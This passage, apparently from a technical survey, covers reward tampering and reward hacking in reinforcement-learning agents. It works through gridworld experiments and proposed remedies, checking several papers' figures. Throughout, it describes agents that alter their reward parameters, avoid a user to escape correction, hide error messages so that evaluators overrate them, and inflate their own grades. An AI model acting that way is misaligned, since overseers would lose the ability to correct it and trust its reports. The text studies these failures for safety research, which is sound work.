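| Avoid the user, bring both rocks | 20 steps | 2, then 160 | −2, then −160 |
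| Set both parameters to +1, bring everything | 30 steps | 3, then 210 | −1, then −70 |

An agent that maximises observed reward chooses the last plan, which requires flipping only one parameter because θ_rock starts at +1. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, although the agent touches nothing, because the designers relied on the agent to pass the user and receive the correction.

With these set-up times, the honest plan earns the most reward in episodes of up to 30 steps, the plan with both rocks in episodes of 30 to 50 steps, and the plan with everything in longer ones. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, found that foresight mattered similarly for planning agents on boards from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. Each board had a tile that let the agent corrupt its reward, its reward function or its observations. Agents with limited computing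 power sometimes missed the opportunity, but they took it consistently when the experimenters made them plan far enough ahead.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, while a dotted arrow leading to a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. In Rocks and Diamonds, two kinds of path lead from an action to a later reward:

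```
action → positions of rocks and diamonds → reward
action → reward parameters → reward
```

The designers want the agent to earn reward only through the positions of the objects. Tampering is possible because the agent can also increase its reward by changing the reward parameters.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. If every path from that thing to a reward passes through a later decision by the agent, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

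These rules can exclude an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. For example, if the reward function gave the maximum reward in every state, the path through the parameters would still exist, but the agent would have no reason to use it.

Designers could try to stop the agent from tampering with its reward function by isolating or encrypting the function. Everitt and colleagues doubt that this would work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to change the objective so that tampering no longer increases what the agent maximises.

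### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a change in 2007 for agents able to rewrite their own code, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimisation. At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps, where S_t is the state and Θ_t is whatever reward function will be in place at that time. The modified agent instead maximises

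$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent uses its current reward function, Θ_k, to judge every future state. No action can change Θ_k, because Θ_k was fixed before the agent acted.

Suppose the user has already corrected the parameters. A standard agent expects a reward of 3 per step from flipping θ_rock and gathering everything. The modified agent scores that plan with the present parameters, which give 1 − 2 = −1 per step, so it prefers to bring only the diamond, for a reward of 1. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a small test on an earlier version of this grid in which an agent trained along these lines did not tamper with its reward function.

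The agent's response to being corrected also depends on whether it is designed to plan for changes to its reward function. At the start of the episode, when the reward function still favours rocks, an agent that plans for such changes may foresee that meeting the user would lead it to clear the rocks away later. That is a loss under its current reward function, so it avoids the user. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its current reward function has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out, so it may go on collecting rocks if its route never crosses the user's tile. It may also push the diamond into a corner and be unable to retrieve it after a correction. Everitt and colleagues note that Q-learning may naturally ignore future corrections in this way, whereas some variants of SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, may take them into account.

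The agent must be able to query the reward function for the reward it would give in an imagined state. Changing the function must also have no useful side effects. If other people can inspect the function, an agent might alter it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. If the user reacts to changes in an informative way, an agent that foresees its own corrections might change the function just to see the reaction.

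### Tampering with inputs and feedback

Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't protect the reward function's inputs. In another version of Rocks and Diamonds, the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area in the latest camera image, which covers four cells. The agent can step on a special tile to, in effect, tape a small picture of a diamond to the lens. With four pictures in place, it can walk to the goal area and collect a reward of 4 per step instead of 1. The current reward function counts the pictures as diamonds, so the agent can increase its reward without changing the function.

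One proposed remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that learns to predict future images has a reason to keep track of where the real diamond is, because the pictures on the lens can come off. A reward function based on those beliefs could then reward the agent only for the real diamond. This assumes that the function can interpret the beliefs correctly and that observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

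Majha and colleagues object that a cleaning robot rewarded for believing the room is tidy might edit the part of its memory that stores that belief. Everitt and colleagues suggest having the agent judge its plans with its current model of the world, as well as its current reward function, and ignore later changes to either. The agent would then gain nothing from a plan to edit the model.

A designer could also base the reward on the whole history of observations and actions. In principle, such a function could give reward only for the exact moves that bring in the diamond, but a designer who knew those moves could program them directly.

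Feedback tampering happens earlier, while a person is still shaping the reward function. Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to remove the incentive:

- As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent can treat the person's feedback only as evidence about the true reward. Distorting the evidence would then only mislead the agent. However, the designer must supply a correct model of how feedback relates to the true reward, including what corrupted feedback looks like. The agent can't learn this relationship from experience because it never observes the true reward. It might also seek information by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the person.
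- The agent can maximise the reward function that the person would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Manipulating the person in reality doesn't change what would have happened in that case. The agent must be able to predict the hypothetical feedback, which requires a good causal model of the person.

Decoupled approval also weakens the link between tampering and reward, by having the overseer judge a different action from the one the agent carries out.

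### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), studied agents that learn their reward function and pursue it at the same time. They define two properties that such learning should have. It is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the expected reward function it will end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the agent is only discovering facts about its environment. Formally, the probability of learning reward function R after history h must then take the form

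$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu} P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

where μ ranges over the possible environments. The agent's actions can change its evidence about which environment it is in, but not which reward function is right in that environment. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but unriggable learning can still be influenceable.

In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. On a 4 × 3 grid, the agent starts with money one cell to the north, a stethoscope one cell to the south, its father one cell to the west and its mother two cells to the east. The answer from the first parent it visits determines its reward function. If the answer is "banker", the money is worth 10, and if it is "doctor", the stethoscope is worth 1. An agent that asks neither parent uses the average of the two reward functions. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The experimenters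 treat the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | Learning process | What the agent learns to do | Reward by its own function | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
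| Always the same, either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what its mother will say, and it could earn 9.9 by going straight to the money. It makes the detour because the money is worth the full 10 only after it hears her say "banker". The extra steps reduce its reward under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that riggable learning is always vulnerable to this kind of waste, at least after some relabelling of the reward functions.

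When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking because the answer would make the money worthless. When the answers are independent, asking either parent gives the same chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. But the agent asks its father because he is closer, and follows the wrong advice half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues repair the process by defining the reward as what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. In the first case, the agent no longer needs the detour, and in the second it goes for the stethoscope. To avoid rigging, however, designers must decide a great deal in advance, because a learning process that lets people change the reward function while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable.

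### Approval from a partial view

An agent can also gain approval by controlling what its evaluator sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reward models trained on a person's comparisons of incomplete records of behaviour.

The evaluator sees observations o, assigns a probability B(s′ | o) to each sequence of events s′ that might have produced them, and judges the record by its expected return:

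$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o)\,G(s')$$

Here s is what actually happened and G is the true return. If each state always produces the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, the return as it appears to the evaluator, up to a constant. An agent trained on that model therefore maximises how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver for a reward of 1. It can then try to install a second package that depends on the driver. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, but this brings an additional penalty, set here at 5. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log shows nothing after the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure.

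The table compares two situations. In one, the second installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator, on seeing such a log, suspects a hidden failure with probability 20 per cent. In the other, the installation succeeds a fifth of the time, and that probability is 80 per cent.

| Plan after installing the driver | Trusting evaluator: true return | Apparent return | Suspicious evaluator: true return | Apparent return |
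|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −1 | 1 | −7 |
| Try the second package openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Try it with errors hidden | 1 | 5 | −5 | −3.4 |

With the trusting evaluator, the agent learns to hide errors, although it would do better to attempt the installation without hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the agent's behaviour looks better than the best policy's and the evaluator overestimates it by more. With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but stopping looks like a cover-up, so it attempts another installation that will probably fail, to leave a visible record. This is overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices true return to reduce the evaluator's underestimate.

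At least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy. A policy's average apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks better than another but is worse must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

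The result assumes that evaluators do not know the agent's policy. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing what the agent did. Accounting for the evaluator's limited view in the learning algorithm also helps. In four simulated cases where ordinary training had chosen the wrong action, Lang and colleagues gave the algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, and it found the right action in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, so the comparisons could not determine a separate reward for each setting.

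### What the arguments assume about the agent

Ring and Orseau's agents are ideal planners that no computer could run, and they have already explored enough to suspect that the delusion box exists. Analysis with causal diagrams requires weaker assumptions, but it shows only that ways to gain reward exist, not that a particular agent will find them. The remedies also require an agent that can query its reward function, so that it can judge plans by the current version, and that has a causal model with which to predict hypothetical feedback.

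A tabular Q-learning agent has none of these, and it cannot consider the effect of an action it has never tried. In Rocks and Diamonds, stepping on a parameter tile while the goal area is empty does not immediately change the reward. To learn to flip the parameter, the agent would have to flip it by chance, later bring an object to the goal, and repeat this often enough for the higher reward to raise the values of the earlier moves. Its table must also have separate entries for each setting of the parameters, or the agent cannot connect the flip with the later reward.

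An agent does not need to plan in order to tamper, however, if it can discover tampering through exploration. Armstrong and colleagues' agents used tabular Q-learning with only 36 states (twelve positions combined with three possible beliefs about the reward function), yet they learned to seek out or avoid a parent depending on how this affected their reward. Africa and Ting found that language models trained by a policy-gradient method, with their own grades as the reward, learned to inflate those grades. In that setting, tampering takes a single action that is available in every episode. An agent trained on approval from an evaluator with a partial view also does not need to know that the evaluator exists, because the learned reward already favours whatever looks good in that view.

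## Experiments in which designers plant the false reward

The simplest way to study a false reward is to plant one in the gridworld. The experimenter then knows which cell gives too much reward, by how much, and what the agent should have done instead, and so can test a remedy against an error of known size. But the experimenter also chooses what the error looks like, and some errors are much easier to remedy than others.

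### A corrupt tile among good ones

Everitt and colleagues tested their 2017 theory of corrupted reward on a board of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles show their true reward of 0.9. Every other tile is worth 0.1, and walking into a wall earns nothing. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, the task never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

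The experiment compared three learners over 100 runs of a million steps each. Ordinary Q-learning took a random action 10 per cent of the time. Softmax Q-learning was more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values. The quantilising agent picked a tile at random from those showing a reward of at least δ and stayed on it. The table gives the average true reward per step.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
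|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 per step on all three boards, but almost none of it was true reward. The agent stayed on the corrupt tile and earned its small true reward when random moves took it onto other tiles. Softmax earned slightly more true reward but observed much less reward, about 0.66 per step. The quantilising agent observed between 0.84 and 0.98, roughly as much as Q-learning.

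The corrupt tile's reward is only 0.1 higher than a goal tile's, which isn't enough to justify a long walk. At this discount factor, staying is worth 9 to an agent already on a goal tile. Moving to the corrupt tile is worth 9.1 from two moves away, but only 8.3 from three. An agent that had settled on a goal farther from the corrupt tile could therefore have stayed there, so Q-learning's consistent failure may be partly due to the layout.

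The quantilising agent should behave the same way at all three thresholds, because no tile shows a reward between 0.1 and 0.9. It should draw evenly from the goals and the corrupt tile, which would give an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals fit this well. With one goal, the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 gave 0.133 and 0.049, which are too far below 0.45 to be chance over 100 runs, so the simulated agent can't have been drawing evenly between the two tiles.

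The averages also hide how much runs differ. An agent that draws a goal tile earns 0.9 per step from then on, while one that draws the corrupt tile earns nothing. Even with four goals, about one run in five should fail completely.

Everitt and colleagues note that choosing at random helps because the errors that matter coincide with the states the agent prefers, and that it would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. They compare it to the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but slow on a few, so programmers often shuffle the list first. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, driving in circles scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. They guess that a quantilising agent would probably need to give up only about that much of its score for its random draw to include many winning policies.

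Mancuso and colleagues planted an error with a more recognisable pattern. On their two 25-cell boards, the true reward falls smoothly from 10 near the goal to 6 at the far edges, but two or four cells with a true reward of 6 have an observed reward of 11. An agent trained with PPO on the observed reward went straight to a corrupt corner, with an observed return of 73 and a true return of 48.

Their remedy assumes that the true rewards of two cells never differ by more than the number of moves between them. A corner showing 11 beside a cell showing 7 breaks that rule, so the algorithm marks the corner as corrupt and replaces its reward with the lowest value that the clean cells allow, 7 − 1 = 6, which happens to be the corner's true reward. With this correction, the agent earned a true return of 64, the best possible, on both boards, but it needed about twice as many episodes as an agent given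 the true rewards.

### Traps that the annotators disagree about

Disagreement among overseers could also reveal a false reward. If several people rate the same cell and their ratings differ widely, an agent should perhaps trust those ratings less. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, builds a remedy on this idea and tests it on boards with traps, which are cells that give too much reward.

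The smallest board has 36 cells, and the agent starts in one corner. Entering the trap gives an observed reward of 4, reaching the goal gives 10 and ends the episode, and other moves give −0.1. Episodes last at most 40 steps, training takes 500 episodes, and γ is 0.95. The trap is six moves from the start. If the goal is in the opposite corner, it is ten moves away, and the board matches the worked break-even example in distances, goal reward and discount factor.

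In that example, with a penalty of 0.1 per move, a cell that gives a reward on every visit becomes worth more than the goal once that reward reaches 0.95. The 40-step limit raises this threshold to about 1, so a trap reward of 4 is about four times the minimum needed to divert the agent. If the trap gave its reward once and ended the episode, 4 would be far too little.

The ordinary Q-learning baseline behaved as the calculation predicts. An agent that walks straight to the trap and steps on and off it can enter 18 times in 40 steps, and the baseline averaged 16.2 visits. Its observed return was 57.8, compared with 9.1 for walking directly to the goal. Its true return was −19.8, with the 40 steps contributing −4 and each trap visit about −1.

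Singha also describes a version in which the trap pays 8, about eight times the break-even, but does not report its scores separately.

#### The uncertainty discount

The remedy trains five value estimators from different random starting points. For each action it computes their average estimate, μ, and their standard deviation, σ_m, which is large where the estimators disagree. Three simulated annotators also rate the reward, and the standard deviation of their ratings is σ_h. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest score:

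$$\text{score}=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

The experiments use λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, so the agent divides each estimate by 1 + σ_m + σ_h. If the estimators agree and the annotators' ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the action's score is half its estimated value.

Singha removed parts of the method in turn to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
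| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Five estimators, no discount | 14.8 |
| Five estimators and annotators, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for estimator disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 (± 1) |

Measuring uncertainty without acting on it made little difference. The version that used only estimator disagreement cut visits to the trap by three quarters. But disagreement among estimators normally shrinks as they gather experience, and Singha observes this too. Annotator disagreement at the trap stayed high throughout training, and the paper credits this with preventing a relapse.

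Disagreement among the annotators stayed high at the traps because the simulation builds it in. The third annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, while the other two annotators are as consistent at traps as elsewhere. These settings give a typical spread among the three ratings of about 0.6 at a trap and 0.2 elsewhere, so the designer's choice of noise in effect marks the traps for the agent.

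The annotators may help the agent even more than that. The main text describes one of them as mildly tempted by the traps, but the appendix formulas centre all three annotators' ratings on a quantity called r_true. If r_true is the hidden true reward, as its name suggests, the agent could average the three ratings to get an unbiased estimate of the reward it is supposed to pursue.

Singha explicitly assumes that the expected error in a reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two uncertainties. This can hold when an overseer is confused, but it fails when all the overseers make the same confident mistake, because σ_h is then close to zero and σ_m shrinks as the agent revisits the cell. In further tests with up to 30 per cent random noise added to the ratings, the treated agent's safety violations stayed below one on average. But random noise makes annotators disagree, so these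 tests don't cover mistakes that all the overseers share.

#### Avoiding the trap without reaching the goal

With the remedy, the true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, which is exactly what an agent earns by spending 40 steps on empty cells. An agent that avoided the trap and walked to the goal would earn 9.1.

The treated agent's reported observed return is 9.1, as if it had reached the goal, but its reported true return is −4.0. These figures are hard to reconcile, since an agent that stays out of the traps should have nearly equal observed and true returns. Singha gives the gap as 3.2, but it is 13.1, and averaging the gap run by run could only make it larger. With the corrected figure, the remedy closes 83 per cent of the baseline's gap instead of the 96 per cent reported.

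A comparison on a 100-cell board settles the question for that board. Ordinary deep Q-learning made about 4,290 trap visits in its last 100 episodes, or 42.9 per episode, and the treated agent made 274, or 2.74 per episode. If an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent never reaches the goal, v visits bring a return of

$$4v-0.1(100-v)=4.1v-10$$

This gives 165.87 for deep Q-learning and 1.23 for the treated agent. These figures, and those for the three other algorithms in the comparison, match the paper's mean rewards to the last digit. None of the agents can have been reaching the goal. Singha explains the treated agent's low reward as a deliberate result of avoiding the traps, but walking to a goal in the far corner would have earned 8.3.

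The scoring rule may keep the agent from the goal. Suppose the estimators learn from the observed reward in the usual way, and the agent stands beside the trap. Entering and re-entering the trap is worth about 40, but the paper reports annotator disagreement there of up to 1.25, which would reduce the score for entering to about 18. Stepping away and coming back is worth about 36, and this score is barely reduced because the move leads to an ordinary cell. So the agent steps away, and from there the most valuable move is back towards the trap. It would move back and forth near the trap until the episode ended, never entering it and earning a true return of −4.0.

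The trap counts are also inconsistent. A second table for the 100-cell board also covers the last 100 episodes, but it gives 141 visits for the baseline and 10 for the remedy, roughly a thirtieth of the counts in the first table. The second table also lists 16.2 visits for the 36-cell board, which elsewhere is a figure per episode. But 141 can't be a figure per episode, because an agent that must step off a trap before re-entering it can make at most 50 visits in 100 steps. The remedy probably does reduce trap visits, since the reductions are similar in both tables (93 and 94 per cent), but the size of the reduction in visits per episode is uncertain.

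Singha also proves that learning with the discount converges, but the proof concerns a different rule:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow w(s,a)\,\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

In the proof, the weight w reduces only the immediate reward. It cancels in a comparison of two sets of Q-values, so the standard argument for Q-learning still applies. The scoring rule in the experiments instead divides the whole value estimate, including future rewards, when the agent chooses an action. The proof also assumes that w is fixed, but disagreement among the estimators changes during training.

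On the 36-cell board, the rule in the proof might not keep the agent away from the trap. Dividing the trap's reward of 4 by 2.25 leaves 1.8, well above the value of about 1 at which the trap and the goal are equally good. For the goal to become the better choice, the combined uncertainty would have to exceed 3, or 7 if the trap's reward were 8.

### Checking each experience before learning from it

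Current-reward-function optimisation means judging the future by the present reward function. Ordinary Q-learning cannot do this because it neither plans ahead nor queries a reward function. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) adapt the idea to such learners in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's values, and uses the agent's present values to judge whether the agent should become what learning from that experience would make it.

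A small grid called Box Moving illustrates the method. The agent moves up and down a corridor containing arrow tiles. Stepping on an arrow pushes a box in that direction, and a box that reaches the top returns to the centre. The designers want the box to keep moving up, which the agent can achieve by alternating between two up-arrows. In the full version, a faulty cell at the bottom also gives a reward of 5 every time the agent presses it. To press it repeatedly, the agent has to keep stepping on down-arrows, which push the box the wrong way.

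#### The procedure on Box Moving

Before the agent meets the faulty cell, it trains for 1,000 steps in a safe version that lacks it. During this time it learns Q-values and a separate reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action. The agent then enters the full version and eventually steps on the faulty cell:

1. The agent compares the reward of 5 with its reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a small threshold, it stores the experience and continues as usual. Here they differ greatly, which triggers a check.
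2. It makes two copies of its Q-network and trains each for 500 updates. Both learn from the stored experiences, but one also sees the new experience in every batch. That copy learns to seek out the faulty cell.
3. It runs each copy's policy from the starting state 20 times, for 30 steps each, and scores the runs with its present reward model and Q-values.
4. The copy that seeks the faulty cell pushes the box down. The reward model has never learned that the cell pays 5, so this copy scores lower. The agent throws the new experience away and restarts the episode. If the score had been equal or higher, it would have stored the experience.
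5. It performs an ordinary training update from the experiences it has kept.

For a run of n steps, the score in step 3 is

$$\text{score}=\hat r_0+\gamma\hat r_1+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}\hat r_{n-1}+\gamma^n\hat q_n$$

where each r̂ is the reward model's prediction for one step and q̂ₙ is the Q-value at the end of the run, an estimate of what would follow. The agent keeps the reward model and the Q-values fixed during a check, so the new experience can't influence its own evaluation.

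Opryshko and colleagues also tested an agent that discards every surprising reward. This takes less computation than forecasting, but the agent fell short of the best performance because it lost useful information too. A control version of Box Moving shows the benefit of forecasting. In it, the cell that gives a reward of 5 is at the top, where collecting the reward doesn't interfere with moving the box up. The reward is just as surprising, but the agent that forecasts accepts it and learns the best policy.

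The forecast also has to run long enough. Comparing policies before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because one update barely changes behaviour. By the time behaviour does change, the Q-values and reward model already favour the false reward. Very short scoring runs also failed in early trials, because a policy that stayed put and collected the false reward could outscore one that had to cross several poor states to reach a better state.

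#### The 2ε guarantee

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for each check. Suppose the score Ĵ of any policy under comparison is within ε of its true return J. Write π⁺ for the policy forecast with the new experience and π⁰ for the one without it. Then:

- If J(π⁺) is more than 2ε below J(π⁰), the agent rejects the experience.
- If the agent rejects the experience, J(π⁺) is less than 2ε above J(π⁰).
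- If the agent accepts the experience, J(π⁺) is at most 2ε below J(π⁰).

Each score can be wrong by at most ε. In the worst case, the agent overrates the worse policy by ε and underrates the better one by ε, so the scores still rank the two correctly if their true difference is larger than 2ε.

How useful this is depends on the size of ε, for which the paper gives a limit:

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R+\gamma^n\varepsilon_Q$$

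Here ε_R is the reward model's largest error on any state and action, measured against the true reward, and ε_Q is the corresponding error in the Q-values. With the gridworld settings of γ = 0.95 and n = 30, ε is 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. An error of 0.1 in the reward model alone can add 3.1 to the 2ε margin, on boards where rewards run from −1 to 1 and no return can exceed 20. In practice the two scores tend to err in the same direction, so the comparison is more reliable than one would expect from the limit.

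The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so each experience accepted in a long series could cause a loss of up to 2ε, and these losses could add up. Also, ε is small only if the reward model evaluates the faulty cell correctly without having been trained on it, which is most of what the method needs to achieve.

#### Results on seven tasks

The team tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each. The gridworlds were Box Moving, Absent Supervisor, Tomato Watering and a version of Rocks and Diamonds in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The robots were an arm, a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah". The robot tasks had added bonuses that imitate a tampered reward or a faulty sensor.

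The ordinary learner on the gridworlds was DDQN, a form of deep Q-learning. On the robot tasks it was TD3, an algorithm for continuous movement. In the gridworlds, DDQN collected the false rewards while its true performance fell. On all seven tasks, agents using the new method ended with performance close to that of an "oracle", an agent trained on the true reward. On three of the gridworlds, they reached strong performance sooner than the oracle. The checks made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

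In Tomato Watering, a forecast based on what the agent sees under the bucket would favour standing there, so the experimenters supplied a model of the garden that tracks which plants are really wet. The method prevented hacking only with this model. The other main experiments also used the environment's true dynamics for the scoring runs. On Box Moving, a model learned from 50 episodes of random movement worked just as well.

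A simpler baseline did surprisingly well. The experimenters fitted the reward model to the hack-free data, froze it, and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the observed reward, with no checks. This matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks (Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, and all three robot tasks), so on those tasks a reward model fitted to clean data was enough to prevent reward hacking.

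The frozen model failed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten seeds did worse than the worst oracle seed, while the agents with checks performed at the oracle's level. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but Opryshko and colleagues do not consider that comparison fair because it had no access to the special model of the garden. The clearest evidence that the checks help therefore comes from a single gridworld, Absent Supervisor. In one seed of the ant experiment, the agent found errors in the frozen reward model and pursued a predicted return far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed.

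#### Staying close to a safe policy

Another remedy lets the agent pursue the observed reward but penalises it for straying from a trusted reference policy. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) presents a method of this kind that outperformed earlier ones in realistic settings. The agent maximises its observed return J minus λD, where D measures how much the states and actions it visits differ from those of the reference policy.

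Opryshko and colleagues asked whether any value of λ could work on their grids. They took three policies: the frozen policy from the safe version as the reference, a hacking policy, and the oracle. The penalty must be weak enough for the oracle to beat the reference, yet strong enough for the oracle to beat the hacking policy. When hacking strays further from the reference than the oracle does, this requires

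$$\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O}<\lambda<\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}$$

where H, O and F stand for the hacking, oracle and frozen policies. With invented numbers, let the frozen policy observe a return of 10, the oracle 20 and the hacking policy 100, at distances of 0, 1 and 2. Then λ would have to be above 80 and below 10. A hack that pays much more than the task can therefore leave no suitable penalty.

The share of seeds with a suitable λ varied with the grid and with how the experimenters turned Q-values into policies and measured distance. In Rocks and Diamonds, no seed had a suitable λ under any of the four combinations of these methods. In Tomato Watering, at most 30 per cent of seeds did. The share ranged from 0 to 60 per cent in Box Moving and from 40 to 100 per cent in Absent Supervisor.

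The experimenters tested how the objective ranks three finished policies, but did not train agents on it. The reference was also fairly weak, since the frozen policy had learned only in the safe version. A reference closer to the oracle would need less room for improvement.

#### The need for clean data

Both the full method and the frozen reward model depend on experience that contains no hacking. On Box Moving, the method without pretraining did no better than ordinary DDQN. Some seeds avoided hacking after 100 steps of pretraining in the safe version, and all did after 300, even though most had not yet learned the best policy there. For the robots, random movement provided clean enough data because it was unlikely to trigger the bonuses. In the grids, an exploring agent finds the false reward quickly, so the experimenters had to build a version of each board without it.

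The safe version also has to resemble the full one. In Absent Supervisor, drawing ten supervisors instead of one made detection less reliable, although the change was purely visual. Removing two walls after pretraining had a similar effect. The networks had not seen such boards and made poor predictions about them.

More seriously, the method can't reject a false reward that the agent already values. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where the boat collects boosts instead of finishing the race. If the early data include the reward for boosts, the reward model learns it as a legitimate part of the task, and the check doesn't reject it. The same would happen with an overseer who approves of a worthless cell from the start of training.

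### What a planted error can show

Planting a false reward helps experimenters study the learner. Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there. The experimenters knew the tile was worthless, so an unclear objective can't explain the failure. Because the rewards are known, a claimed success can also be checked by arithmetic, as with the agents that avoided Singha's traps but never reached the goal.

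A planted error is weak evidence of how often overseers make such mistakes, or of whether real mistakes have the feature that a remedy relies on. In Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, the designer gives the remedy a description of the error. A cleaning robot on a 25-cell board can carry four pieces of dirt to a bin or hide them under rugs, and a sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. An agent trained on the sensor's count, plus a bonus for approaching dirt or the bin, ended with a sensor score of 23 but delivered no dirt to the bin.

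Osei's remedy applies a penalty of 2 whenever the agent covers dirt or ends the episode still carrying some. The repaired agent had the same sensor score of 23, covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. It also learned from 20 demonstrations of genuine cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

Osei proves that the agent's gain in sensor score always equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number of penalised acts. The penalty therefore measures the gap between observed and true reward exactly, which is possible because the designer knew both ways of fooling the sensor and listed them. By the same equation, the repaired agent still fooled the sensor once. It finished the episode holding a piece of dirt, so it gained 3 for two deliveries.

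A designer who doesn't know where the reward is wrong could ask for feedback on the agent's behavior and correct the reward during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how this can stall. On a tomato-watering grid with a sprinkler that gives false reward, the agent trained on the flawed reward went to the sprinkler and stayed there. One repair method, RRM, then had data only from that part of the board, so it kept revising the reward there and never learned how much reward the tomatoes should give.

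Small changes to the existing boards would make the tests harder. With four corrupt tiles and one goal, the quantilising agent would have a one-in-five chance of picking the goal and an expected true reward of 0.18. Singha's three annotators could all rate the trap at 4 with little noise, which would remove the disagreement that the discount depends on. The faulty cell in Box Moving could give a reward of 5 in the safe version too, so that the agent's current values would already favour it when the checks began.

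## Experiments in which the approval model is learned

In the planted-error experiments, a designer chose which cell would give too much reward. When a program learns its reward from people's judgements, a false state can arise without anyone choosing it, either because people give feedback in a way that violates the learning algorithm's assumptions or because their judgements fit several reward functions and the program learns a wrong one.

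### From judgements to a reward model

The simplest feedback is a rating of what the agent has just done. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, fit a model to such ratings with a method called TAMER. A person watches the agent and presses one key for reward (+1) or another for punishment (−1). Because people react late, the method divides each key press among the steps that took place between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier. Every step then has a label h, which is 0 if no key press counts towards it. The program moves its prediction R̂(s, a) towards the label. In a linear model, which multiplies features f of the state and action by weights w and adds up the results, the update is

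$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\,h-\hat R(s,a)\,]\,f(s,a)$$

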